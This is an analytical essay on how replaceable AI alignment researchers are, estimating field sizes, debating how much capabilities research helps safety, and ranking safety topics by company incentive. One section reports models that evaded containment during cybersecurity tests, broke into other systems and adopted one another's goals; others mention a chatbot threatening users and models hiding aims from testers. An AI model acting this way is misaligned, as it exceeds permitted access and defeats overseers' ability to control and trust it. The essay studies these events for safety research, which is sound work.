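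| Population | Total, with the smaller groups inside it | People to add |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated alignment researchers | 600 | 600 |
| Everyone who publishes safety papers | 4,400 | 3,800 |
| Everyone in safety or neighbouring subjects | 12,300 | 7,900 |
| All machine-learning researchers | 52,800 | 40,500 |

The second row assumes that every dedicated researcher also publishes at these conferences. If none did, the row would add 4,400 people instead of 3,800, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. Overlap between conferences is a larger uncertainty and could reduce the bottom three totals by as much as half.

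When outsiders have low weights, counting the dedicated researchers again among all machine-learning researchers changes the total very little. At a weight of 0.01, the 600 dedicated researchers add only six effective searchers. Counting people twice at full weight causes a larger error. Adding the 373 company staff to the 600 people on the organization list gives 973 instead of about 890, because 85 of the staff were already on the list.

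Part-time work can lead to the opposite mistake, discounting the same person twice. Someone who spends 40% of their time on safety might count as 0.4 of a full-time equivalent. If the estimate of attention then takes off another 60% for the same reason, they count as 0.16. Either the headcount or the attention weight can account for the split, but not both.

It's best to give a large group on the boundary its own row. Suppose 200 people in merged research and safety teams would each spend half as much time on a problem as a typical alignment researcher, with equal skill. Their weight is 0.5, so they amount to 100 effective searchers, whatever they are called. Counting them with the dedicated researchers, at a weight of 1, would give 200, and counting them with other capabilities researchers, at 0.01, would give two. The difference between those two counts is a third of the size of the dedicated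 field.

### People who join before the deadline

A headcount includes only the people in the field at one moment, but people who enter next year can also find the result before the deadline. A total of researcher-years includes them too. One person searching for one year adds one researcher-year, and someone who joins six months before the deadline adds half of one.

With no growth, 600 people supply 1,800 researcher-years in three years. With growth of 26% a year, the number of people after t years is 600 × 1.26ᵗ, and the researcher-years are the area under that curve:

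researcher-years = 600 × (1.26³ − 1) / ln 1.26 ≈ 2,600

As it grows, the field averages about 675 people in the first year, 850 in the second and 1,070 in the third, for a total of about 2,600 researcher-years. Researcher-years multiplied by r, the yearly rate at which one typical alignment researcher finds the result, replace λT in the formula for replaceability. If r is 0.0005, the chance that someone in the field finds the result within three years is 59% without growth and 73% with it.

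The growth rate is uncertain. An exponential curve through the data behind the 2025 list rises by 21% a year, which would give about 2,400 researcher-years. Taking the rise from 200 to 620 people in listed organizations at face value implies growth of 46% a year and a total of about 3,300. An undercount at the start matters at least as much. If the field had 900 people then and grew by 26% a year, the total would be 3,900.

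Newcomers also need time to learn. If nobody leaves the field, people in their first year supply about 470 of the 2,600 researcher-years. Counting that year at half weight reduces the total to a little under 2,400.

The effect of growth depends on the deadline. Growth of 26% a year adds 75 researcher-years to 600 over one year, but over ten years it raises the total from 6,000 researcher-years to almost 24,000. A forecast that depends on a decade of steady growth deserves little trust.

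The other populations are growing too. The number of papers accepted at the three conferences rose by about 29% a year from 2019 to 2025. If the number of machine-learning researchers grows from 52,800 at the same rate, they will supply about 238,000 researcher-years over three years, compared with 158,000 if their number stays the same. But each author may be writing more papers, in which case the number of researchers is growing more slowly.

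## How much capabilities work already bears on alignment

Converting a headcount into a number of effective searchers requires weighting each person, partly by how much attention they give to alignment. The work that people outside the alignment field already do is some evidence about that attention, because part of it helps make AI safe, even though they do it for other reasons.

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, estimated that academics outside the alignment field contributed on at least the same order as the people inside it. He was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had low confidence in his numbers. He wrote for members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement had made AI safety a priority partly because so few people seemed to work on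 it. In 2017 the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours put the number at fewer than 100 worldwide.

That estimate covers direct effort, which is work by people consciously trying to solve a problem. Indirect effort comes from people who work on something adjacent or pursue their own interests, and it can be larger. For example, few researchers study the causes of ageing directly, but biomedical research as a whole is enormous and probably produces most of the progress against ageing.

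Whether indirect effort counts as safety research depends on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple one in *What Is AI Safety?*, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this definition doesn't fit how safety researchers and organizations think and talk. It would exclude an engineer who makes a model harder to fool only because customers complained. But the engineer's motive matters for replaceability only as evidence of how likely such work is to produce the result.

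### Leech's model

Leech reasoned that some capabilities work also makes present systems safer, and that some work on present systems will help to align far more advanced ones. For example, a system that a little noise can reliably break is both less safe and less useful, so people have two reasons to make it robust. Transparency, or giving people more direct access to what a model has learned, was already fashionable among academics, and 6 of 11 alignment proposals in a recent summary relied on it.

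The size of the outside population came from a rough estimate of academic computer scientists working on AI, which gave 84,000 to 103,000 people. To find the relevant part of their work, Leech used four shares:

- C is the share of AI work that goes to capabilities.
- S is the share that goes to short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing kinds of system.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
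- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the alignment of extremely advanced systems.

The safety-relevant share of all the work, SR, is then

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The product C × CS × SL is the capabilities work that falls within both overlaps, CS and SL. S × SL is work that was about short-term safety from the start, so it only needs to fall within SL.

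Leech put guesses for the four shares into an online calculator and warned readers not to trust the average results, which varied enormously. The values here are illustrative and not his. Suppose C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 10% and SL is 20%. Then

SR = (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.016 + 0.010 = 0.026

so 2.6% of academic AI work is relevant. With 90,000 academics, that is as much work as 2,340 people do. Capabilities research supplies 1,440 of them and short-term safety research 900. Only 2% of capabilities work is relevant in this example, against 20% of short-term safety work, but there is sixteen times as much of it.

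Leech then applied a discount, because work that isn't aimed at a problem usually does less to solve it. Many people in the alignment field were also cynical about universities, citing paperwork, pressure to publish quickly, conformity and a habit of disclosing everything. For the sake of argument, he set the discount very high, assuming that a unit of adjacent academic work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at advanced AI. The 2,340 people are then equivalent to 468 alignment researchers. Using the ends of his population range instead of 90,000 gives 437 to 536.

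The alignment field was much smaller. One review of the 2019 literature included about 110 researchers who had published that year, so in the example the academics contribute more than four times as much as the field. They would still contribute as much as the field if SR were only 0.6%, or about one paper in 160.

Leech meant the result as a lower bound. He left out industry, disciplines other than computer science, and the best-known academic safety centres, whose staff he counted as part of the alignment field. He also ignored some strengths of universities, such as senior researchers who can train juniors, influence on policy and access to government money. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, doubted that the senior researchers were much of an advantage. His impression was that most academic safety researchers had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment.

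### The size of the discount

Shlegeris objected mainly to the 80%. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that indirect work deserved a heavier penalty. He suggested working backwards from each side's total contributions, and guessed that the alignment field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

If 110 people do 70% of the valuable work, the total is equivalent to the work of 110 / 0.7, or about 157, alignment researchers. Everyone else contributes the remaining 47. Dividing 47 by 2,340 gives 0.02, a discount of 98%.

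| | With Leech's discount | With Shlegeris's 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on adjacent work | 80% | 98% |
| Value of the 2,340 academics, in alignment researchers | 468 | 47 |
| Academics' share of all valuable work | 81% | 30% |

The two views differ by a factor of ten, but Leech's main claim holds up better than that gap suggests. Even on Shlegeris's figures, the academics contribute 43% as much as the alignment field, which is arguably still the same order of magnitude.

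The 98% depends on the illustrative shares. If SL were 5%, only 585 academics' worth of work would be relevant. Leech's discount would make that equivalent to 117 alignment researchers, while Shlegeris's estimate would stay at 47 and imply a discount of 92%. If SL were 50%, the figures would be 5,850 academics, 1,170 alignment researchers and a discount of 99%. Quoting either person's discount without the corresponding value of SR is therefore misleading. Shlegeris's estimate also depends on the size of the alignment field. Leech knew of only 37 people who both posted on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, and worked on alignment full time. Using 37 instead of 110 reduces the outside contribution on Shlegeris's view from 47 to 16.

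Neither Leech nor Shlegeris had much evidence about value. As a check, Leech listed mainstream academic work that bears on alignment. The list included inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave; TAMER, a 2009 method for training a system on a person's feedback; and adversarial training, in which a model practises on inputs designed to fool it. He added that two works from the alignment field in 2019 alone seemed more significant than anything on the list. One was an account of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent, and the other was an analysis of how a trained system might come to pursue its own goals. Shlegeris replied that nine academic contributions in two decades, compared with two better ones in a single year, did not fit Leech's claim about relative productivity.

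Leech answered that he had just happened across the nine, and that if he could think of nine, there were probably many more. That is fair, but it makes the list useless as a measure of the total. The comparison with 2019 is also shaky, because a year is very little time to judge how important a theoretical paper will be. Leech agreed that weighting work by value would be better than counting heads and asked whether anyone had reviewed past contributions that way. He later wrote that the model could be extremely useful if someone replaced the headcount with "any proxy of productivity on the real problem". Nobody in the discussion offered one, so the choice between 80% and 98% remained a matter of judgment.

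### Reasons for a larger discount

Shlegeris favored the heavier penalty because he thought alignment probably requires very focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, asked how much less useful someone's work becomes if they study a relevant topic without knowing that advanced AI could be a catastrophic risk. He would not have been surprised by a loss of 10% or of 98%. Those losses would leave the 2,340 academics in the example equivalent to 2,106 or 47 alignment researchers. If the loss is near the high end, Kovařík thought, persuading academics to work on the problem deliberately could bring huge gains.

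Leech thought it would help to divide the control problem into parts and see where indirect work was much less useful, but he was already nervous about how many adjustable numbers the model had. He had also tacitly assumed that general AI research skills carry over fairly well to alignment. He acknowledged that he did not know how often scientists solve a problem inadvertently, and that he was relying on the overlap shares to cover the effect of actually trying. If a low SL already reflects how seldom unfocused work helps, taking off another 80% for lack of focus penalizes the academics twice. A separate discount is right if SL covers only the topic of the work.

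A single discount also has to cover very different subjects. A commenter who was introducing AI models into hospital radiology clinics believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI systems had very little value for understanding how they work inside, because most of it aims to increase users' trust. But the commenter also thought Leech had missed a great deal of useful commercial work on robustness, such as the work hospitals need to detect scans that show the wrong part of the body or differ from the images a model learned from. Applying the same 80% discount to papers on both subjects would probably overrate explanation research and underrate robustness research.

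Opinions differed even more on formal methods, which prove that a program meets a precise specification. Researchers at several leading universities were trying to apply them to AI safety. One commenter objected that nobody can yet write a specification for "is aligned", or even for recognizing kittens, so there is nothing useful to prove. On that view, the work becomes relevant only after alignment researchers supply the specifications, and its SL is close to zero until then.

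The discount may also grow over time. Another reply distinguished work that provides tools and theory for AI research in general from work on the alignment problem itself. As a field grows, it branches into more topics, so progress slows on any topic that isn't one of its main interests. Suppose 10,000 researchers divide evenly among 50 topics. If the field grows to 30,000 people and 150 topics, each topic still has 200 people, even though the total headcount has tripled. Real fields divide less evenly, and if alignment became a main interest, the number of people working on it would grow faster than the field.

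Leech acknowledged that a gradual discount makes sense only if short-term and long-term safety are similar problems. If they are so different that solving one does almost nothing for the other, SL is near zero, and so is the formula's result, however many academics there are. To avoid this, he needed to assume only that at least some work on current systems will transfer. A still weaker version of this assumption would count indirect benefits, such as making AI systems that help with alignment research or giving sceptical colleagues convincing examples of the problem.

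The case for some transfer has become stronger since 2020, because the most capable systems are still large neural networks, which outsiders also study. An SL of exactly zero is therefore hard to defend. But methods that work on today's models may not work on much more capable ones, and people who expect a sharp break between the two can still defend a very low SL.

### Whether indirect effort changes the picture

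Some commenters accepted that the indirect work existed but questioned what followed from it. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that most problems have indirect contributors, so counting them makes AI safety look less neglected relative to other causes only if it receives more of this help than those causes do. Another commenter drew a comparison with animal welfare, which nobody would call crowded just because many academics study animals.

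Todd's point is sound for someone choosing between causes. They can even leave indirect effort out of the headcount, as long as they allow for it when judging how much additional direct work would achieve. An estimate of replaceability has no later step to correct the omission. If an outsider would have found the result, leaving that outsider out makes the estimate wrong, whatever happens in animal welfare or climate research. Leech similarly replied that the absolute amount of help matters, for replaceability among other things, and that people in the field need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them.

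A large total can also leave out work on a necessary problem. One commenter noted that some parts of AI safety can substitute for each other, so neglecting one does little harm, but others are complements and must all succeed. If a safe system needs both robustness and some way of giving it the right goals, academics equivalent to 468 alignment researchers would make no progress on the goals problem if they all worked on robustness. Leech accepted this and said he had not meant that direct work was unnecessary.

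Another objection was that most mainstream research speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety, and so brings the deadline closer while helping to find alignment results. For example, if outside work raises the discovery rate from 0.1 to 0.15 a year but shortens the time available from five years to three, the chance of finding a result in time falls from 39% to 36%. This counts against assuming that academic AI research benefits safety overall. The objection matters little for how replaceable one alignment researcher is, because the mainstream research and the deadline are the same whether or not that person is there.

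After the discussion, Leech judged that his argument was sound but his numbers were wrong. The replies mostly support this. Nobody showed that the outside contribution was negligible, and several critics agreed that some mainstream work helped. The discussion did not settle the size of the discount, the value of SL or how often inadvertent solutions occur.

### Changes since 2020

Leech's figures describe a field of about 110 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the current count at roughly 600 but still leaves out most indirect effort. Its compiler, Stephen McAleese, gave the example of someone who considers themselves a language-model researcher and splits their time between running ordinary benchmarks and working on alignment.

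Leech also predicted that academic incentives, such as prestige and the habit of following leading researchers, might one day produce more safety work than the original field could. This has partly happened. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has risen steeply. That share is closer to a measure of direct effort and isn't an update of Leech's S, because it covers misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems rather than the safety of existing ones. Outsiders who write such papers are now working on the problem directly, so a discount for not aiming at it no longer applies to them. *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's broader count of publications worldwide, also found fast growth, but safety was still a very small share of all AI research up to the end of 2023.

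Industry's role has grown in a way that Leech's model did not cover, as he and one of his critics both expected. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and non-profits increasingly do the safety work that universities might have done, although many students are now drawn to the subject. A 2025 review of technical safety research by Arb Research, to which Leech contributed, estimates that over 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment. Most of them are on companies' post-training teams, which adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training by correcting its outputs. The review calls this work enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious.

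Those 500 people are nearly as many as the whole dedicated field, and the old dispute over how much to discount capabilities researchers applies to them. They count as 100 alignment researchers with Leech's discount and 10 with Shlegeris's. The Arb review lists the assumptions that would have to hold for their approach to be enough, including that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Anyone who doubts these assumptions will prefer the lower number.

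There is also some evidence that outsiders have found particular results first. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream academic venues. These researchers have an interest in getting credit, and a method can look familiar without being the same. But where the complaint is right, nobody needs to estimate whether someone else would have found the rediscovered result, because someone already had.

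### Relevant work and potential discoverers

An estimate of relevant work can't go directly into the formula for the discovery rate. SR measures an amount of work, so the 2,340 in the example could be 2,340 academics whose whole output is relevant, or 90,000 who each spend about six days a year on something relevant. A group of full-time specialists may well include someone who would solve a hard problem, but six scattered days a year are much less likely to be enough for anyone in the larger group.

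Much relevant work also helps other people find a result without making its author a potential discoverer. A faster way to run experiments on language models, for example, helps everyone who is looking for flaws in them. In the model, this raises r, the yearly rate for a typical alignment researcher, but does not change the number of searchers. Counting the toolmakers as searchers too would count their help twice.

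SR also misses people who do nothing relevant today but would turn to the problem if the result were still missing.

The biggest difference is that Leech's total covers all of AI safety, while a particular result belongs to one area of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of the 2,340 academics work on robustness and five work on detecting hidden aims in models. After removing the person who found each result, 10 alignment researchers remain on the robustness problem and 20 on hidden aims. If r is 0.002, the chance that someone finds the result within five years varies with the weight given to each academic, as follows.

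| Result | Academics ignored | Weight 0.02 (98% discount) | Weight 0.2 (80% discount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robustness method | 10% | 23% | 82% |
| A test for hidden aims | 18% | 18% | 19% |

The number of potential discoverers of the robustness method depends almost entirely on whether Leech or Shlegeris is right about the discount. Their disagreement hardly affects the number for the test for hidden aims, because so few academics work on that problem or anything close to it.

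## Which alignment results capabilities researchers have reason to seek

How hard capabilities researchers would look for a missing safety result depends largely on the trouble that the gap causes them.

### How a gap becomes visible

Capabilities researchers would work on alignment problems that hurt their company's products, reputation or legal compliance, even without any particular interest in alignment. If nobody had found a way to make chatbots follow instructions, companies would have had little to sell, so their product teams would have kept looking. Other unsolved alignment problems leave a product working but embarrass its maker, as when Microsoft launched Bing Chat and an alter ego called Sydney threatened users. An unsolved problem can also cause a company to break a rule, such as a privacy law that lets people demand the deletion of their data.

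A model that hides its aims during testing causes no such trouble, at least at first, because it passes its tests and satisfies its users. A company without a test for hidden aims therefore has no way of knowing that it needs one.

When a gap becomes visible can matter more than how much attention it gets now. Suppose the deadline is five years away, and others would find a result at a rate of 0.02 a year while nobody outside the alignment field notices the gap, and at 0.5 a year after a public failure. If the failure comes after one year, the rates add up to 0.02 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.02, and the chance that someone else finds the result in time is 1 − exp(−2.02), or 87%. If the failure comes after four years, the chance is 44%. If there is no public failure before the deadline, it is 10%.

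### What three companies chose to study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides the best baseline for what companies study under these incentives. It classifies 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, assigning each to the one approach that fits it best. Because companies keep some research private, it also assesses whether each approach would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

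| Approach | Share of papers | Reasons for a company to pursue it | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 39% | More helpful products, fewer offensive replies | Slow payoff from the more speculative methods |
| Interpretability | 24% | Ideas for better models, easier hiring | Few customers notice; may bring on new rules |
| Robustness | 13% | Fewer embarrassing failures, sales in high-stakes settings | Some loss of peak performance |
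| Safety evaluations | 11% | Compliance, credible claims of safety | A failed test can harm the company's reputation |
| Power-seeking | 4% | Less liability for serious accidents | Limits what a system can do |
| Honesty | 4% | More reliable products | Some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 3% | Possible future rules | No early benefit to products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 3% | Privacy law, evidence for regulators | Little gain in usefulness |
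| Model organisms | 1% | Little beyond the findings themselves | Alarming publicity, possible legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | AI agents that cooperate well | Unclear who is to blame for a failure |
| Control | 0% | Safer use of models that may be misaligned | Awkward publicity |

Usefulness explains the top of the table well. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot far more helpful. But the incentive varies a great deal within that category. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. This may one day help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it's still too speculative to improve a product soon, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that are ready to use. Someone who finds a result about debate is therefore harder to replace than you would expect from the 39% figure.

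Interpretability research is harder to explain by incentives, because few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought the subject's high share might reflect that company's values and history. If so, much of the attention to interpretability could disappear if people at one company changed their minds.

The shares are only a rough measure of attention. Companies have good reason to keep robustness research private, since publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. The search also missed some relevant Google DeepMind work on how AI systems interact, because of its title or because the first author worked elsewhere.

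A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), broadly confirms the pattern. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities', so commercial incentives do not seem to drive companies away from the subject as a whole.

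Commercial incentives seem to affect which risks companies study. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Companies had 24 papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, and universities had 28. On misinformation, companies had 8 and universities had 53. Universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers overall, so accuracy made up a larger share of companies' papers than of universities', and misinformation a much smaller share. Inaccuracy makes a chatbot a worse product, while misinformation often harms people who aren't the company's customers.

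Only about 4% of company papers mentioned any of the high-risk areas in the search, including medicine, finance and persuasion. A keyword search is crude, but a low figure is plausible. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down problems with products already on sale, and detailed evidence of harm could help someone sue them. A company may therefore fix an embarrassing fault quietly or avoid studying it.

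### The areas expected to stay neglected

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three approaches: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Building a model organism, such as a deceptive model for study, makes an alarming news story, and proof that a company knew of a danger could count against it in court. When several companies' AI systems cause a failure together, it is hard to blame any one developer, so none gains much by preventing it. Safety by design means developing alternatives to today's neural networks, perhaps with mathematical proofs that they are safe. This work gives a company nothing to sell for years.

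An event in July 2026 tested these forecasts. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and within days AI executives demanded a fuller explanation, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

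OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI did not say how many staff it had moved, but it acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

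The forecast about multi-agent safety has not held at OpenAI. The company now lists multi-agent alignment among its areas of work and is training models to distrust unauthorized instructions, because its agents had adopted one another's goals too readily. Delaney and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They expected the subject to become more relevant as companies released systems that act on their own, but thought that unclear blame might continue to discourage work on it. In this case, it was clear whose models were responsible. The forecast may still be right about failures involving several companies' systems.

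For model organisms, the evidence so far mostly supports the forecast. Very few safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences are about them. Companies publish much of their work elsewhere, though, so this is better evidence of neglect by conference authors than by companies. Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach, and Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic's researchers might continue with it despite the usual commercial incentives. But a company whose model misbehaves without being built to may see less need to build one that does so by design.

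The forecast about safety by design also looks right for companies. OpenAI's response relies on isolating, monitoring and retraining the kind of model it already has. But governments can fund work on safety by design. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to research on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, so a count limited to companies would miss many of the people looking for such a result.

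Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. OpenAI's new rules are some evidence for this. They require automated monitoring of the written reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing.

The shift came late even at OpenAI. An internal team had seen some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a first security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The pause and the transfer of staff came only after the models had broken into another company's systems.

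### Safety work that rules require

A law can give researchers a reason to seek an alignment result before anything goes wrong. Researchers first took up unlearning largely because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. Using it to remove knowledge of bioweapons came later. When Google DeepMind held a competition for new unlearning methods, more than a thousand teams entered. Few of them can have come from the alignment field, which had only a few hundred technical researchers at the time.

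Recent American rules are broader. California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026, and an Illinois law signed in July will require annual independent audits from 2028. The White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These laws and commitments create demand for tests and monitoring methods that an auditor can check, but not for results that nobody yet knows how to evaluate.

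Lawmakers also tend to require only what companies can do. China's 2023 draft rules required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version left this out, probably because no existing system could comply. Rules may even discourage research. If better interpretability made it feasible for lawmakers to demand an explanation for every decision, a company that didn't want to provide them would have a reason to study something else.

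### Whether outside work replaces company work

If companies have their own reasons to do safety research, outsiders who do similar work may add little. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay written after the Hugging Face incident, gives a simple model. A company spends money on safety until another dollar spent there brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders do some of the useful safety work for free, the company moves money to capabilities.

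In symbols, let s be what the company spends on safety and x the value of similar work by outsiders. Let B′(s + x) be the commercial benefit of the next dollar of safety work, which falls as the total grows, and let k be the benefit of the next dollar spent on capabilities. The company chooses s so that

B′(s + x) = k

Safety budgets are small compared with capabilities budgets, so moving a little money between them hardly changes k. The equation then fixes the total, s + x, and each dollar of outside work reduces the company's spending by a dollar. For example, if the total is $100 million and outsiders contribute $30 million, the company spends $70 million.

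Outside work fully replaces the company's own spending only if the company would have paid for all of it. If it would have paid for just $10 million of the $30 million, it cuts its own spending to $90 million and the total rises to $120 million. If the work has no commercial value, the company would have spent nothing on it, so all the outside work is additional. The essay makes the same exception for ambitious alignment work and for research that helps prevent catastrophes but does little for business. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) likewise advises governments and other public-interest funders to support specifically the alignment work that reduces risks of accident or misuse.

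Counting capabilities researchers as potential discoverers works best for narrow product problems. OpenAI is already training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. If an outside group published a similar method this year, OpenAI would probably have it a few months sooner at most.

It fits less well where outside work makes a company's own spending more productive. Under the model, if outsiders successfully demonstrated control, B′ would rise and companies would spend more, so the total would rise by more than the outsiders contributed. Delaney and colleagues thought company work on control might begin this way.

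Companies can also fail to develop a worthwhile method when its benefits are spread across the industry. Suppose a method would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would pay for it alone, so an outsider who developed it would be doing work that no company would otherwise have done. The companies could share the cost, but only if they overcame their rivalry and any concerns about competition law.

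Two projects can also look alike without being substitutes. Companies have reason to develop safety evaluations, but also to make them easy to pass. A lenient test does not replace a strict one, although a survey of papers would count both as evaluations. The equilibrium essay also concedes that people who care about preventing catastrophe may do better work than people who only want to improve a measurable score, and that companies need such people to avoid merely covering problems up.

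The essay is also about the total amount of safety work, not particular results. A company might respond to a missing result by spending the same money on a different safety method, which would leave the total unchanged and the result still missing. Replaceability requires the company to find that result, or an adequate substitute, before the deadline.

The essay's second argument is that warning signs make companies and governments more aware of risk, so they do more safety work. That work reduces the warning signs, and awareness falls again, a cycle the essay compares to a thermostat. If a result that prevented visible failures had been missing, the extra failures would have prompted other people to look for it.

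The author admits that this correction can be late and uneven. It also adjusts safety work to the problems people see, which may be far fewer than those that exist. And it stops working once an AI system is capable enough for its first serious failure to be irreversible, because nobody would then have time to look for the missing result.

### Faults that customers cannot see

A common objection to relying on commercial incentives is that they reward systems for appearing to do what users want. A company can use human ratings to train a chatbot until it stops insulting people, but that doesn't show whether the same training will work on a system whose output people cannot judge. On this view, companies will prevent another Sydney but do little about deception or long-run risks. Their success with visible faults may make them overconfident about these other problems.

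Proponents reply that nobody can sell a system that pursues the wrong goals. A cleaning robot that occasionally injured a child would have no market, and no government would knowingly permit a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. People also can't reliably check 100,000 lines of complicated code, so human ratings will stop being enough as systems improve. To sell these more capable systems, a company would have to solve scalable oversight, one of the harder alignment problems, and convince a worried public that it had.

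The Hugging Face incident gives this reply some support, since misbehaving models delayed OpenAI's research. But those models left evidence of what they had done. The reply works only if customers, regulators or the company can tell that a system has the wrong goals, and a successfully deceptive system would keep them from finding out. A company may also accept more risk than the public would, because it weighs only its own losses.

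Commercial success alone has not secured attention to long-run risks. *Why AI safety should be for profit* lists OpenAI as a counterexample to its own thesis, because safety researchers who left in 2024 said the company had given safety goals a lower priority. Two years later, OpenAI moved staff towards safety after a public failure, as one would expect if attention follows visible trouble. The reply is therefore convincing for faults that appear in testing or use, including some difficult ones, but weak for faults that stay hidden.

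### How quickly researchers change topic

Even a strong incentive takes time to work, because researchers have to leave other projects and learn a new subject. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how reluctant scientists are to do this. He used data from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, which sometimes invites applications for research on topics it chooses.

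The data covered 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health, and such grants typically pay $2–3 million over four years. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic of each call. With this measure, Myers could compare the effects of similarity and money on the decision to apply.

Similarity mattered far more, and being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a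 year. The published abstract gives no figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. It adds that they may be more than offset, because the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive.

If AI researchers behaved similarly, much of the new attention would come from people already close to the problem. Suppose that, out of 50,000 researchers, the closest 1% each had a weight of 0.1 and everyone else had a weight of 0.001. The 500 closest would amount to 50 effective searchers, and the other 49,500 would together add only about 50 more.

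AI researchers can probably change topic more easily than medical scientists, who may need new equipment or patients. Someone who trains language models can often use the same computers and code to study a safety problem. Company managers can also reassign people without waiting for them to apply. OpenAI reported moving staff within about five weeks of disclosing its role in the incident. But much of the work it described, on security, monitoring and training, was close to what its staff already did, so the move is weak evidence about how soon they could contribute to a mathematical theory of safe AI. The rising share of conference papers about safety shows a larger shift, but over several years.

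A delay in researchers' response matters most when a gap becomes visible late. In the earlier example with a five-year deadline, suppose the discovery rate doesn't rise until a year after the public failure. If the failure comes after one year, this delay lowers the chance of finding the result in time from 87% to 79%. If the failure comes after four years, the delay lowers the chance from 44% to 10%, the same as if nobody had noticed the gap.

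### A ranking by incentive

The table ranks types of result by how much reason capabilities researchers would have to look for them if they were missing at the end of 2026. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above, and results within a type can differ widely.

| Incentive | Type of result | What happens while it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Making models follow instructions; reducing factual and coding errors | Products work badly and customers leave |
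| Strong | Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs; monitoring and containing AI agents | Public failures and break-ins |
| Fairly strong | Evaluations that rules require; oversight of work that people cannot easily check | Companies struggle to show that a product is safe to release |
| Moderate | Interpretability; safe interaction between AI agents | Failures are harder to explain or prevent |
| Weak | Model organisms; strict tests that a company's own models might fail | Dangers stay unproven, which can suit the company |
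| Very weak | Tests for well-hidden aims; safety by design; theory for much more advanced systems | Nothing that a customer or regulator would notice |

The rankings of the top and bottom rows are the most secure, because they depend on what products need and what people can see. The middle rows depend more on events. Agent monitoring and multi-agent safety would have ranked lower before July 2026, and they could fall again if several years passed without another serious incident. For such results, it's better to estimate attention separately for a future with another public failure and one without, and then average the chances of discovery.

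## Whether capabilities researchers have the skills and access needed

Besides attention, a capabilities researcher's weight depends on skill, meaning how much an hour of their work on a problem is worth compared with an hour of a typical alignment researcher's. Skill concerns only the hours people would spend on the problem itself, so the abilities of those who would never work on it don't matter. Leech applied his 80% discount to work that people do for other reasons, so it doesn't imply a skill of 0.2.

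### What skill consists of

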